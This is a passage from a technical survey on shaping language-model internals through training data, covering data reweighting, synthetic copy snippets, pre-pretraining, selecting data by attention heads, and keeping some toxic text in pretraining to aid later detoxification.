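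The reweighting did more than penalise long answers. In a single run, the researchers weighted pairs by length alone, on a matching scale. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard comparisons but fell to 46.3% on Easy ones, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. The researchers did not tune the strength of the length weighting, so a milder version might have done better.

Because each training pair has its own weight, Wang and colleagues could investigate a serious side effect. Some RM-Bench questions only look dangerous, such as one about killing an enemy in a video game, and the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. On the Easy version of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The method had sharply reduced the weights of 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a much longer answer, and the researchers suspected that this caused the drop. Resetting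 those weights to 1 and retraining raised accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons.

The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also raised Hard accuracy in two related Gemma models, by 16.0 points in the one with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points in the one with 27 billion. They raised it by only 2.8 points in Meta's Llama 3.1, which has a different architecture. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the original calculation, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

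This is much better evidence that the method can be useful at scale, but it has limits. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench for both the target and the main test, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The changes were again far too large for the linear equation to be accurate, so they used it as a guide to the direction of the change and tuned the strength by experiment. They also targeted benchmark losses and did not examine any circuit in the retrained models, so the experiment does not show whether patterning can build or suppress a chosen circuit in a model of this size. Other recent work, such as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), uses susceptibilities to study how models respond to data.

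Both patterning studies calculated the changes to the data from trained models and kept them fixed throughout retraining. The best data weights may change as a model develops, as they did for repeated tokens in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Wang and Murfet plan to adjust the data during training, and suggest that a brief change at the right moment might be enough for ordinary data to complete the circuit afterward. That could also reduce computation, since they would not need susceptibilities for the whole run.

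## Adding synthetic text to build a circuit

Wang and Murfet changed how much weight a model gave to repetitive text already in its training data. Another option is to add synthetic text purely to exercise a circuit. Sabry and Belz (2025) did this for induction heads in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using a method called Bi-Induct. The added text strengthened the heads in their smaller models, but the models were no better at learning from examples in the prompt and were worse at predicting ordinary text.

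### Copy snippets among natural text

A Bi-Induct snippet begins with 20 random tokens. After a space come the same 20 tokens, in either the original or the reverse order. With five tokens, and a dot for the space, the two kinds look like this:

- Forward copy: P Q R S T · P Q R S T
- Backward copy: P Q R S T · T S R Q P

An induction head can predict the second half of a forward copy from its second token onward. Backward copies, the control, contain just as much repetition, but the correct next token is the one that came before the current token's earlier occurrence. A third version picked the direction at random for each snippet.

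Sabry and Belz placed a snippet in front of a natural text with probability

$$m(t)=\max\left\{m_0\left(1-\frac{t}{T_a}\right),\,0\right\},$$

where $t$ is the number of natural tokens used so far. They set $m_0$ to 0.5 and $T_a$ to the whole training budget. Half of the natural texts therefore had a snippet before them at the start of training, a quarter had one halfway through, and almost none did at the end. Induction heads form early, which is why the snippets were most frequent early on.

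They trained decoders with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public text collection, using about 20 tokens per parameter. All models of one size had the same sequence length and number of updates, so they used the same amount of compute. Each snippet therefore replaced some natural text and had to help the model more than that text would have.

Sabry and Belz chose 50% because it produced stronger and more concentrated induction heads, although 25% gave better overall results in trials on the smallest model. Forward copies starting at 25% gave a perplexity of 23.9, compared with 26.0 at 50%. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The few-shot average was also slightly higher at 25% (31.9 against 30.8).

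### Effects on the heads and on performance

At the two smaller sizes, the snippets had roughly the intended effect on the heads. At the end of training, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers closer to the input than in the natural-text model, and there were slightly more of them. At 1 billion parameters the pattern reversed. Among the top-scoring heads in each layer, 6 showed some induction activity with forward copies, compared with 12 in the natural-text model. Sabry and Belz write that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity, but their measurements support this only for the smaller models. They also did not track the heads during training, so we don't know whether the snippets made the heads form sooner.

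Backward copies produced almost no matching heads, with scores of at most 0.04. The metric may partly explain this, because it measures attention to the earlier copy of the same token, whereas a mirror-image induction head would attend to the token before that copy.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on two groups of few-shot tests, and perplexity on held-out natural text. Backward copies gave similar results to the other two kinds.

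| Measure | Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 benchmarks, three examples each | Natural only | 22.7 | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| | With forward copies | 21.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| | With both kinds | 22.4 | 23.3 | 24.3 |
| 19 simple functions, ten examples each | Natural only | 5.3 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| | With forward copies | 4.1 | 7.8 | 15.2 |
| | With both kinds | 5.2 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| Perplexity | Natural only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
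| | With forward copies | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| | With both kinds | 26.2 | 18.2 | 14.9 |

The benchmark scores barely differ, but this is weak evidence that the snippets had no effect, because models this small are close to guessing on many of the benchmarks. The natural-text model with 1 billion parameters scored 27.7% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, and 49.8% on a test with two options per question.

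The simple functions, such as capitalising a word or picking the first of three items, are more informative. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model averaged 20.0% with ten examples and 9.8% with one, so it was clearly learning from the prompt. It also led by about five points. On capitalising words, it scored 54.8%, against 33.4% for the model trained with forward copies.

### Visible and load-bearing mechanisms

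A high head score shows that some head attends where an induction head would, but not whether removing that head would damage the behaviour it is supposed to support. Sabry and Belz tested this by zeroing the output of the strongest induction head in each layer and comparing the damage with that from removing one random head per layer. They call the strongest heads the top 2%, but because they removed at least one per layer, the true share was about 8% in the smallest model and 4% in the largest.

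The table shows the percentage change in the simple-function score, first for removing induction heads and then for removing random ones.

| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward copies | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With backward copies | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both kinds | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

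Removing induction heads hurt the natural-text model most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few induction heads that the model depends on, while training with snippets spreads the same work over several heads that can replace one another. They think training data designed to build a mechanism should pass this kind of removal test, since a higher head score alone does not show that the model uses the mechanism.

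The principle is sound, but the evidence for the conclusion about these models is shaky. Removing random heads *improved* the smallest natural-text model by 17%, but that is only about 0.9 points on a score of 5.3, roughly the variation between runs. Subtracting the effect of random removal changes the order at 0.5 billion parameters, where the model with forward copies then loses 14.1% and the natural-text model loses 10.4%. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model still loses the most, but its 15.5% loss is not far above the 13.6% for the model with backward copies.

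A small drop is also ambiguous, because weaker heads can take over, as they did in Singh and colleagues' model. A model with many induction heads may depend heavily on induction but little on any one head. Removing more and more induction heads until the model can no longer copy would show whether it depends on the mechanism as a whole.

The induction heads explain only part of the natural-text model's lead. With those heads removed, its score at 1 billion parameters would be about 16.1%, still above the 15.2% of the intact model trained with forward copies. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the natural text that the snippets displaced, which Sabry and Belz acknowledge. Each snippet is only 41 tokens long, but they chose not to save compute by packing snippets tightly with other text. If each snippet took up a whole training sequence, about a fifth of all sequences would have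 been snippets. The similar results for forward and backward copies also suggest that much of the drop in score has little to do with induction. A control with the same number of random tokens and no copying would help separate the two effects.

### Training on synthetic text first

Bi-Induct mixes synthetic text with natural text for most of the run. In pre-pretraining, the model instead trains on synthetic text in a short first stage, then on natural text alone. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compared four formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Three consist of matched brackets. In the fourth, every string is a sequence followed by its copy, much like a forward snippet.

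They expected the best language to have nested structure, as sentences do, and a rule that transformers can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. Shuffle-Dyck, in which brackets of different types may cross, met both criteria and worked best. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on about 30 million tokens of it before 665 million tokens of web text, and the final loss was lower than without the brackets. Training on brackets for longer helped less. The copying language did not reduce the loss at any training length they tried, although it improved accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark. This agrees with Bi-Induct's finding that plain copying is poor training material, at least for predicting natural text.

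The structure of the brackets mattered too. Training on random strings first made the model worse than skipping the first stage. Strings that matched the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples in Shuffle-Dyck but broke its rule helped less than Shuffle-Dyck itself.

Hu and colleagues then trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. When they trained the model on Shuffle-Dyck first, it reached the same final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer.

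They also tested whether the model kept using the heads it had developed while training on brackets. After the first stage, they searched for the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the full model on web text and, at the end, replaced the outputs of the remaining heads with their averages. The selected half predicted text and judged grammar better than either random halves or the heads left out. So the early heads remained important, but the test does not show what they do. They may not be induction heads, since Shuffle-Dyck produced none in *What Survives the Reset*.

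In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on text generated by other simple procedures, such as sorting a sequence or removing duplicates from it. After at most about 10 million of these tokens, small models needed only 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without the procedural text. Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters also improved.

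To find which layers held the benefit, they transferred only some of the weights from the first stage and reset the rest. The attention layers gave the larger gain for undocumented code. For natural language, the feed-forward layers helped more, and transferring them alone was better than transferring everything: the model then needed 42% of the usual web text. Synthetic data can therefore produce useful weights in feed-forward layers as well as in attention heads.

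### Installing the circuit directly

*What Survives the Reset* provides the best test of whether an early induction circuit is useful later. The researchers first trained a 127-million-parameter donor model on 100 million words of English. They then discarded its token embeddings and output layer, so the vocabulary could not carry over, and trained it on 30 million words of different English text. It ended with a much lower perplexity than a model that started from random weights.

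They next copied parts of the donor into random models, or reset those parts in the donor. Copying the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads recovered 79% of the donor's advantage, while copying the first layer with six random heads recovered only 37%. When they reset the circuit but kept everything else, 6% of the advantage remained.

The first layer turned out to be essential because the previous-token heads have to attend by position, whatever the tokens are. This model encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key, some pairs quickly and others slowly. The first feed-forward layer writes the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads build nearly constant queries and keys from it. The match between two positions then depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between them:

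$$\ell(\Delta)=\sum_{p=1}^{32}A_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta-\varphi_p).$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the speed at which pair $p$ rotates, $A_p$ is its strength and $\varphi_p$ is an offset. Setting $\varphi_p=\theta_p$ for the fast pairs makes their sum peak at a distance of one token. The slow pairs hardly change over short distances, so they can subtract a nearly constant amount and reduce attention to other positions.

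The researchers used this account to write the whole circuit by hand into a randomly initialized model. They based it on measurements of the donor but copied none of its weights. After 30 million words, the hand-built model had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a random start. The advantage therefore came from the circuit's function and required no knowledge of English.

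The donor's lead was also temporary. It narrowed as the ordinary model formed its own induction heads, and by 300 million words it was 0.8%, within the variation between runs. By then the best Shuffle-Dyck donor was 3% ahead of the ordinary model, although it had been far behind the English donor early on. A ranking of synthetic data after a short run may therefore be wrong for a longer one.

### Replications and matched compute

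The savings from pre-pretraining are less certain than the early results suggested. The 33% saving at 1 billion parameters came from a single run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages with two tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens). They ran the smallest model three times on each of 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and bracket type. Pre-pretraining helped in all three runs for 20 combinations and hurt in all three for 6. In the other 22, the result depended on the random seed. English did best, with consistent gains in 7 of its 8 combinations.

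In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that the starting weights can matter more than the synthetic data. They first reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from training on patterns generated by cellular automata, grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. They then reduced the scale of the random numbers that initialise the token embeddings, which improved the ordinary model by 9.0% and eliminated the advantage of the synthetic stage.

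With better starting weights, adding a synthetic stage to a fixed amount of natural text still helped when there were only 50 or 100 million natural tokens, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion. At matched compute, no synthetic stage beat natural text on loss, even when the natural text was the same 100 million tokens repeated many times. The largest test used 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, so it is stronger evidence about long runs than the earlier studies. But it does not cover every recipe. Stern and colleagues spent at least 1% of the compute on the synthetic stage, whereas synthetic text made up only a few tenths of a percent of the tokens in the main experiments by Jiang and colleagues. The two groups' procedures also differed.

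The models also lost their ability to predict the synthetic text once natural training began. Stern and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not keep what it learned, but a model can forget how to predict brackets and still reuse the heads. Mixing the same synthetic text into every batch prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve performance on natural text. Bi-Induct also mixed its synthetic text with natural text, so placing all the snippets first is probably not what it lacked.

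### Whether stronger induction heads help

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan found that strengthening induction heads did improve in-context learning. Their experiment differs from Bi-Induct in several ways at once:

| | Chen, Luo and Pan | Sabry and Belz |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 14 to 160 million parameters | 130 million to 1 billion |
| Added text | Natural samples with many repeats | Random tokens, copied once |
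| Duration | Around the time the heads form | Most of the run, with declining frequency |
| Effect on other text | Extra samples inserted | Snippets displaced natural text |
| Outcome | Gap in loss between early and late tokens | Accuracy on few-shot tasks |

Model size cannot be the whole explanation because the two ranges overlap. At 130 million parameters, forward copies lowered the simple-function score from 5.3% to 4.1%, although scores this low are noisy.

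The outcome measure probably matters more. An article repeats names and phrases, so a model that copies well will predict its later tokens better. The gap in loss between opening and later tokens captures this directly, though it can also widen only because the model gets worse at the opening tokens. Capitalising a word, however, requires the model to work out a rule and apply it, which copying alone cannot do. In experiments by Şahin and colleagues, models that were poor at copying still learned tasks of this kind.

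The timing of the measurements may explain much of the rest. Chen, Luo and Pan mainly measured models while the heads were forming, and the heads later reached similar scores with or without the added text. The hand-built circuit likewise helped a model that had not yet formed its own. Sabry and Belz measured only finished models, and even the smallest had trained on 2.6 billion tokens, about six times as many as the longest run in *What Survives the Reset*. Any head start could have disappeared long before then. Stronger induction heads most likely help early in training and matter little once an ordinary model has caught up.

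A direct test would train models of one size, ideally 1 billion parameters, on natural text alone or with one of three additions: copy snippets, repetitive natural samples, or random tokens that contain no copies. Each addition would replace the same amount of natural text, either briefly around the time induction heads form or over most of the run. Researchers would measure head scores, the gap in loss, and few-shot accuracy at many checkpoints, and remove increasing numbers of induction heads.

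Another experiment should train a model with a hand-built induction circuit on natural text alone. The model would have strong induction heads from the start without giving up any natural data. If it learned few-shot tasks sooner but ended with the same performance as the ordinary model, stronger heads would only speed up learning. If it stayed ahead, that would suggest that strengthening induction heads is a useful goal but that Bi-Induct's synthetic text is the wrong way to achieve it.

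## Choosing pretraining text with attention heads

Developers can use a model's existing attention heads to choose among existing texts, instead of writing new text to build a circuit. In *AttentionInfluence*, Hua, Wu and colleagues (2025) disabled certain heads in a small model, measured which documents became harder to predict, and repeated those documents more often when training a larger model, which did better on most benchmarks. The larger model had 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, about eight times the parameters and 20 times the text of the largest test by Stern and colleagues. But the experiment used the heads only to measure the text, and it does not show that the chosen text makes those heads stronger.

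### Retrieval heads

A retrieval head is an attention head that copies information from earlier in the context when the model needs it for an answer. Researchers usually look for one with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hide a short statement, the needle, among long irrelevant passages, ask the model about it, and record where each head attends as the model writes its answer. A head retrieves a token if, at the moment the model generates that token, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ retrieves, the retrieval score is

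$$R_h=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that retrieves six of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.6.

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 5% of attention heads in the models examined were retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from the context. Removing these heads made the models miss facts planted in long texts and invent answers, while removing random other heads did not. Models trained only on short texts already had retrieval heads.

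Induction heads can earn high retrieval scores too, since they help the model continue the needle once it has written the first words.

### Scoring documents by the damage

Hua and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model to choose the text. They gave it 800 prompts, each with a list of random 32-character keys paired with sentences from the web. After three worked examples, the model had to return the sentence paired with a given key. They averaged each attention head's retrieval score over the prompts and selected the top 5%.

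They then made a weakened version of the model by flattening the attention of these heads, so that every position in a text of $L$ tokens received a weight of $1/L$. A flattened head still passes on an average of the whole text but cannot pick anything out of it. Each document's score is the relative rise in its loss:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{weakened}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}.$$

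If the loss on an essay rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the essay scores 0.25. If the loss on a computer program rises from 1.0 to 1.4, the program scores 0.4, although its loss rose by less. Typical losses differ between prose, code and mathematics, so the researchers ranked documents only against others of the same kind.

They assume that documents with high scores require more reasoning, because earlier work suggests that feed-forward layers store facts and attention carries out procedures. But the score measures only how much predicting the document depends on copying. Unlike the influence scores in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, it does not estimate how training on the document would change the heads.

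### The pretraining experiment

The corpus had 241 billion tokens of educational web pages, synthetic textbooks, Python code and mathematical web pages. The top 20% of documents contained 73.1 billion tokens, about 30% of the total, so on average they were about 1.5 times as long as documents in the whole corpus.

Hua and colleagues trained one model on the full corpus plus the selected documents, and a baseline on the full corpus alone, for a trillion tokens each. If they simply pooled the two sets, the first model trained on each selected document about six times and on each of the others about three times. The baseline trained on every document about four times.

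The learning rate was constant for most of the run and fell over the last quarter. The table shows the difference between the models, in percentage points, just before the learning rate began to fall and at the end of the run.

| Benchmark | Baseline at the end | Difference before the fall | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 23.0 | −0.9 | +3.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.0 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
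| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge test) | 19.4 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59.6 | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| AGIEval (exams, in English) | 24.5 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.0 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| MMLU | 50.1 | +3.3 | +1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 58.8 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| RACE (reading) | 41.2 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 35.4 | +3.6 | +0.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 36.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
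| ARC-Easy (science) | 83.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 51.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 75.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24.8 | +3.3 | −0.5 |
| C-Eval (exams, in Chinese) | 33.8 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 48.0 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 70.2 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

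The final average rose from 44.5 to 45.3. Thirteen benchmarks improved and six got worse. Three of the six, PIQA, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, were already behind before the learning rate fell, so the selection probably does lower scores on some tests of common sense.

With one run per condition, it is hard to tell how much of each difference is chance. The largest final gain was on HumanEval, but the model trained on selected text was behind on that benchmark a quarter of the run earlier. GPQA and C-Eval moved in the opposite direction. The gains on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA are more convincing because they were substantial at both points.

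Scoring the corpus also takes computation that the baseline did not use. By the usual estimate (two operations per parameter for each token scored and six for each token trained on), running both versions of the small model over the corpus takes about 3% as much computation as training the large one. The researchers also tried choosing the text with a 7-billion-parameter model, which takes several times more computation. This raised the average by another 0.3 points, though MMLU rose by 1.7 and ARC-Challenge fell by 3.7.

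### Random heads and quality classifiers

To show that the gain depends on retrieval heads, one would flatten random heads instead, select documents by the resulting scores, and train a third model. Hua and colleagues did not do this. They compared the two kinds of head only by testing the small model itself:

| Small model's score | Intact | Random heads flattened | Retrieval heads flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
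| GSM8K | 18.2 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| BBH | 31.7 | 30.1 | 4.3 |
| MMLU | 42.6 | 41.7 | 30.9 |
| HumanEval | 17.1 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| WinoGrande | 60.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 |

Retrieval heads clearly matter for several of these tasks. The researchers also describe a "mirror effect", in which the large model tends to improve on the tasks where flattening these heads lowers scores. This could help predict gains before training, but the pattern is only approximate. Flattening random heads lowers HumanEval scores almost as much as flattening retrieval heads. WinoGrande scores drop only when retrieval heads are flattened, yet the large model got worse at that task.

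Document length is another possible explanation. A long document has more earlier text to retrieve from, so flattening the heads may raise its loss more. Repeating randomly chosen documents of the same lengths would test this.

It is also unclear whether an ordinary quality classifier would do as well. The obvious candidate is the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was trained on a large language model's ratings of educational value. The web pages in the corpus had already passed this classifier, so Hua and colleagues show that their method can improve on that filtering. But they did not train a model on extra copies of the 20% that the classifier rated highest.

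Instead, they used GPT-4o to assess samples of 200 documents from each selection. It labeled 88% of the mathematical pages chosen with attention heads as reasoning-intensive, compared with 52% of those chosen by the classifier. For Python code, the figures were 87% and 76%. The classifier did slightly better on web pages (52% to 49%) and synthetic textbooks (87% to 80%), which together make up about 93% of the corpus. The method may therefore work mainly by finding longer and more complex mathematics and code.

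*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution, reports that an education classifier selected better pretraining data than any attribution method tested, at both stages of pretraining. Those methods estimate a text's influence on a reference task and do not flatten attention heads, so the result does not show whether a classifier would also outperform AttentionInfluence.

### Choosing examples for reasoning

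Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same score to post-training in *AIR*. They selected 1,000 examples from 59,000 questions with worked solutions, keeping the same mix of subjects as s1K, an existing set of 1,000 chosen partly by hand. They scored the examples with a 7-billion-parameter model and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the selected set. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions, a broader mathematics test and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions.

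| Training examples | Solutions by Gemini | Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 47.9 | 60.0 |
| s1K | 56.5 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 with the highest scores | 54.8 | 67.1 |
| s1K, with important steps weighted | not tested | 70.3 |

Selecting examples by score worked much better than selecting them at random and about as well as selecting them partly by hand. With DeepSeek-R1's solutions, it tied with s1K on both competitions, and its gains were mainly on GPQA Diamond.

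For the last row, the researchers split each solution into steps at the line breaks, averaged the rise in loss over each step's tokens, and doubled the training weight of the top 20% of steps. On three of the four tests, the average score was 70.6 without weighting. Doubling the weight of random steps raised it to 70.8, of the steps where the model was least certain to 73.8, and of the steps chosen using attention heads to 76.0.

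So the choice of steps matters, though the advantage over choosing them by uncertainty is less secure. On the 30-problem 2024 competition, the advantage is one extra correct answer. Liu, Wu and colleagues also report results from the settings that did best on these same tests, which favours their method. They do not report results for a version that flattens random heads.

*CircuitSeer* (2025) describes a different way to find and use the heads. Its authors flattened each head of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model in turn and kept the 5% whose loss raised the error most on 300 difficult problems. To score a new problem, they measured how unevenly these heads spread their attention over its $n$ tokens:

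$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\alpha_k-\bar\alpha)^2,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the attention that token $k$ receives and $\bar\alpha$ is the average over tokens. They reason that a problem with several steps has a few key points on which attention concentrates. They drew 10% of about 196,000 problems, with higher-scoring problems more likely to be chosen, and fine-tuned four models. Average accuracy over nine mathematics benchmarks was:

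| Model | Random 10% | Selected 10% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base | 61.2 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 57.8 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.1 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.5 | 12.7 | 25.6 |

The selected data beat random data for every model, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. The comparison with all the data is less favourable to the selected data than it looks. The first model did much better on the 2024 competition when trained on everything (48.1 against 37.5), but worse on some school and university entrance exams. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 14.7 before any fine-tuning, so something evidently went wrong when it trained on the full set.

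This study includes a control with random heads, but the control's figures are unreliable. They match those for randomly chosen *data* to the last digit on all nine benchmarks, although random heads did marginally better according to the text. A more useful comparison is with data selected using scores from all the heads, which averaged 60.0, below randomly chosen data. The choice of heads therefore seems to matter.

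Related methods use other internal signals. *LongAttn* (2025) selects long documents by the share of first-layer attention that goes to distant tokens. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) compares a sample's neuron activations with those typical of the target ability. *From Insight to Action* (2026) uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of values, most of them zero. It keeps the features that affect performance on the task.

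### Generating and scheduling data with circuits

In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) moved from selecting data to generating it. They rated multiple-choice science questions on learnability (how reliably a model learns the answer), challenge (how large the model's error is early in training) and alignment (how closely the weight update from the question matches the update from validation questions).

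For each rating, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring questions and looked for the most important connections between components in each group. They added noise to the input and estimated how much each connection's normal activation contributed to the model's preference for the right answer. They kept the top 250 connections, 0.3% of the total. Disabling these removed at least 98% of the difference between high and low scores for learnability and challenge, compared with 27% and 16% for random connections. The effect was erratic for alignment.

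This does not establish a separate circuit for each rating. All three searches were for connections that support the right answer, and disabling those would disrupt any rating based on the model's answers. A stricter control would disable other connections that are equally important for answering.

To generate questions of a given kind, Lee, Hong and Lee added to the model's activations the average difference between its activations on high- and low-scoring questions. They also adjusted the attention of selected heads, then filtered the output. They mixed the three resulting sets in proportions that changed during fine-tuning:

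| Phase | Learnable | Challenging | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Transition | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Final | 10% | 60% | 30% |

A model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 60% original questions and 40% generated ones, scored 85.8% on new questions from the same source. The score was 83.4% with original questions alone and 83.7% when the generator received only written instructions. On ARC-Easy, a different set of science questions, training on the mix gave 74.6%, below the 76.2% from original questions alone.

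The schedule itself contributed little. In a separate comparison using the same generated questions, it averaged 85.2%, while the reverse order and a constant equal mixture both averaged 84.8%, with standard deviations of about half a point. An ordinary easy-to-hard curriculum did worse, at 82.6%. Steering helped mainly when combined with filtering. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 84.8% with the filter, but only from 82.8% to 83.1% without it. The experiment therefore gives some support for generating data through internal interventions, but almost none for the order derived from them.

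### Whether the chosen text strengthens the heads

Hua and colleagues tracked retrieval heads as their small model trained and found that the heads appeared early and strengthened gradually. They do not report this measurement for the two large models, although their 800 prompts would have been enough to make it. If both large models had similar retrieval heads, the gain would have to come from something else in the text, such as the extra mathematics and code.

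Other experiments show that further training can strengthen these heads. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), continued pretraining raised the average number of retrieval heads from 4 to 7 in one design and from 5 to 6.3 in another, and every existing retrieval head remained. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that training on long texts mostly amplifies heads that already exist. Of the 30 strongest, 24 were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens, and the overlap between later checkpoints stayed above 93%. AttentionInfluence favours long documents, so it could plausibly have a similar effect, but neither experiment compared selected with unselected text.

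The amount of training may also matter. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted about 100 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 until roughly 2 trillion tokens, after which the number rose to between 300 and 449. This result comes from a single run and conflicts with the early, gradual growth in the small model. If the later rise is typical, a run of one trillion tokens would end before most of the heads had formed.

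The best evidence that a text's content affects which heads a model uses comes from fine-tuning. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compares versions of Llama 3 trained on real and synthetic examples of tasks that require finding information in long texts. On one task that combines several facts, the versions trained on synthetic data tended to do better when they shared more retrieval heads with the version trained on real data, with a rank correlation of 0.75. On another question-answering task, the correlation was only 0.22.

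## How much harmful text to include, and when

Developers commonly remove toxic text before pretraining, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such filtering for a new model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for keeping some toxic text, because a model needs enough of it to form a clear internal representation of toxicity, which later training or steering can suppress. In their experiments, models trained on some toxic text at first produced more of it than models trained without it, but produced less after later training or steering to reduce toxicity.

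### Superposition and entanglement

A model often represents a property of text, called a feature, as a direction in the space of its activations. If the activations at some point in the model are lists of $M$ numbers, at most $M$ directions can be at right angles to one another. Language models seem to represent far more features than that, so some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Pushing the activations along one direction also changes any feature whose direction overlaps with it, so an attempt to reduce toxicity could disturb something unrelated.

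Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it shares a line with one of them.

If three features lie in a plane and their lines are evenly spread, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 10 degrees apart and the third is roughly at right angles to both, the third has an entanglement of about 0.09 and the other two have 0.98. So a model can give one feature a clear direction by making others overlap more.

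When there are more features than dimensions, some entanglement is unavoidable. For $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the most entangled feature satisfies

$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i\;\geq\;\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this lower bound is $\sqrt{8/44}\approx 0.43$. The true minimum is a little higher, because reaching the bound would require every pair of the 12 lines to meet at the same angle, which is impossible in four dimensions.

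Li and colleagues used these numbers in a toy experiment. They trained tiny transformers with four-dimensional residual streams on sequences from three Markov chains, each with four symbols. Each chain could produce four distinct sequences, and the researchers treated each of the 12 sequences as a feature. They made one chain rarer than the other two and trained ten models at each level of rarity. The rare chain's features were more entangled than the rest, but as its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. By analogy, toxicity might share its direction with more common features if it is rare in the training text.

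### Adding forum text to a clean corpus

To test this on natural text, Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered web corpus. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, varying their share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models at each level. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, by up to 28%.

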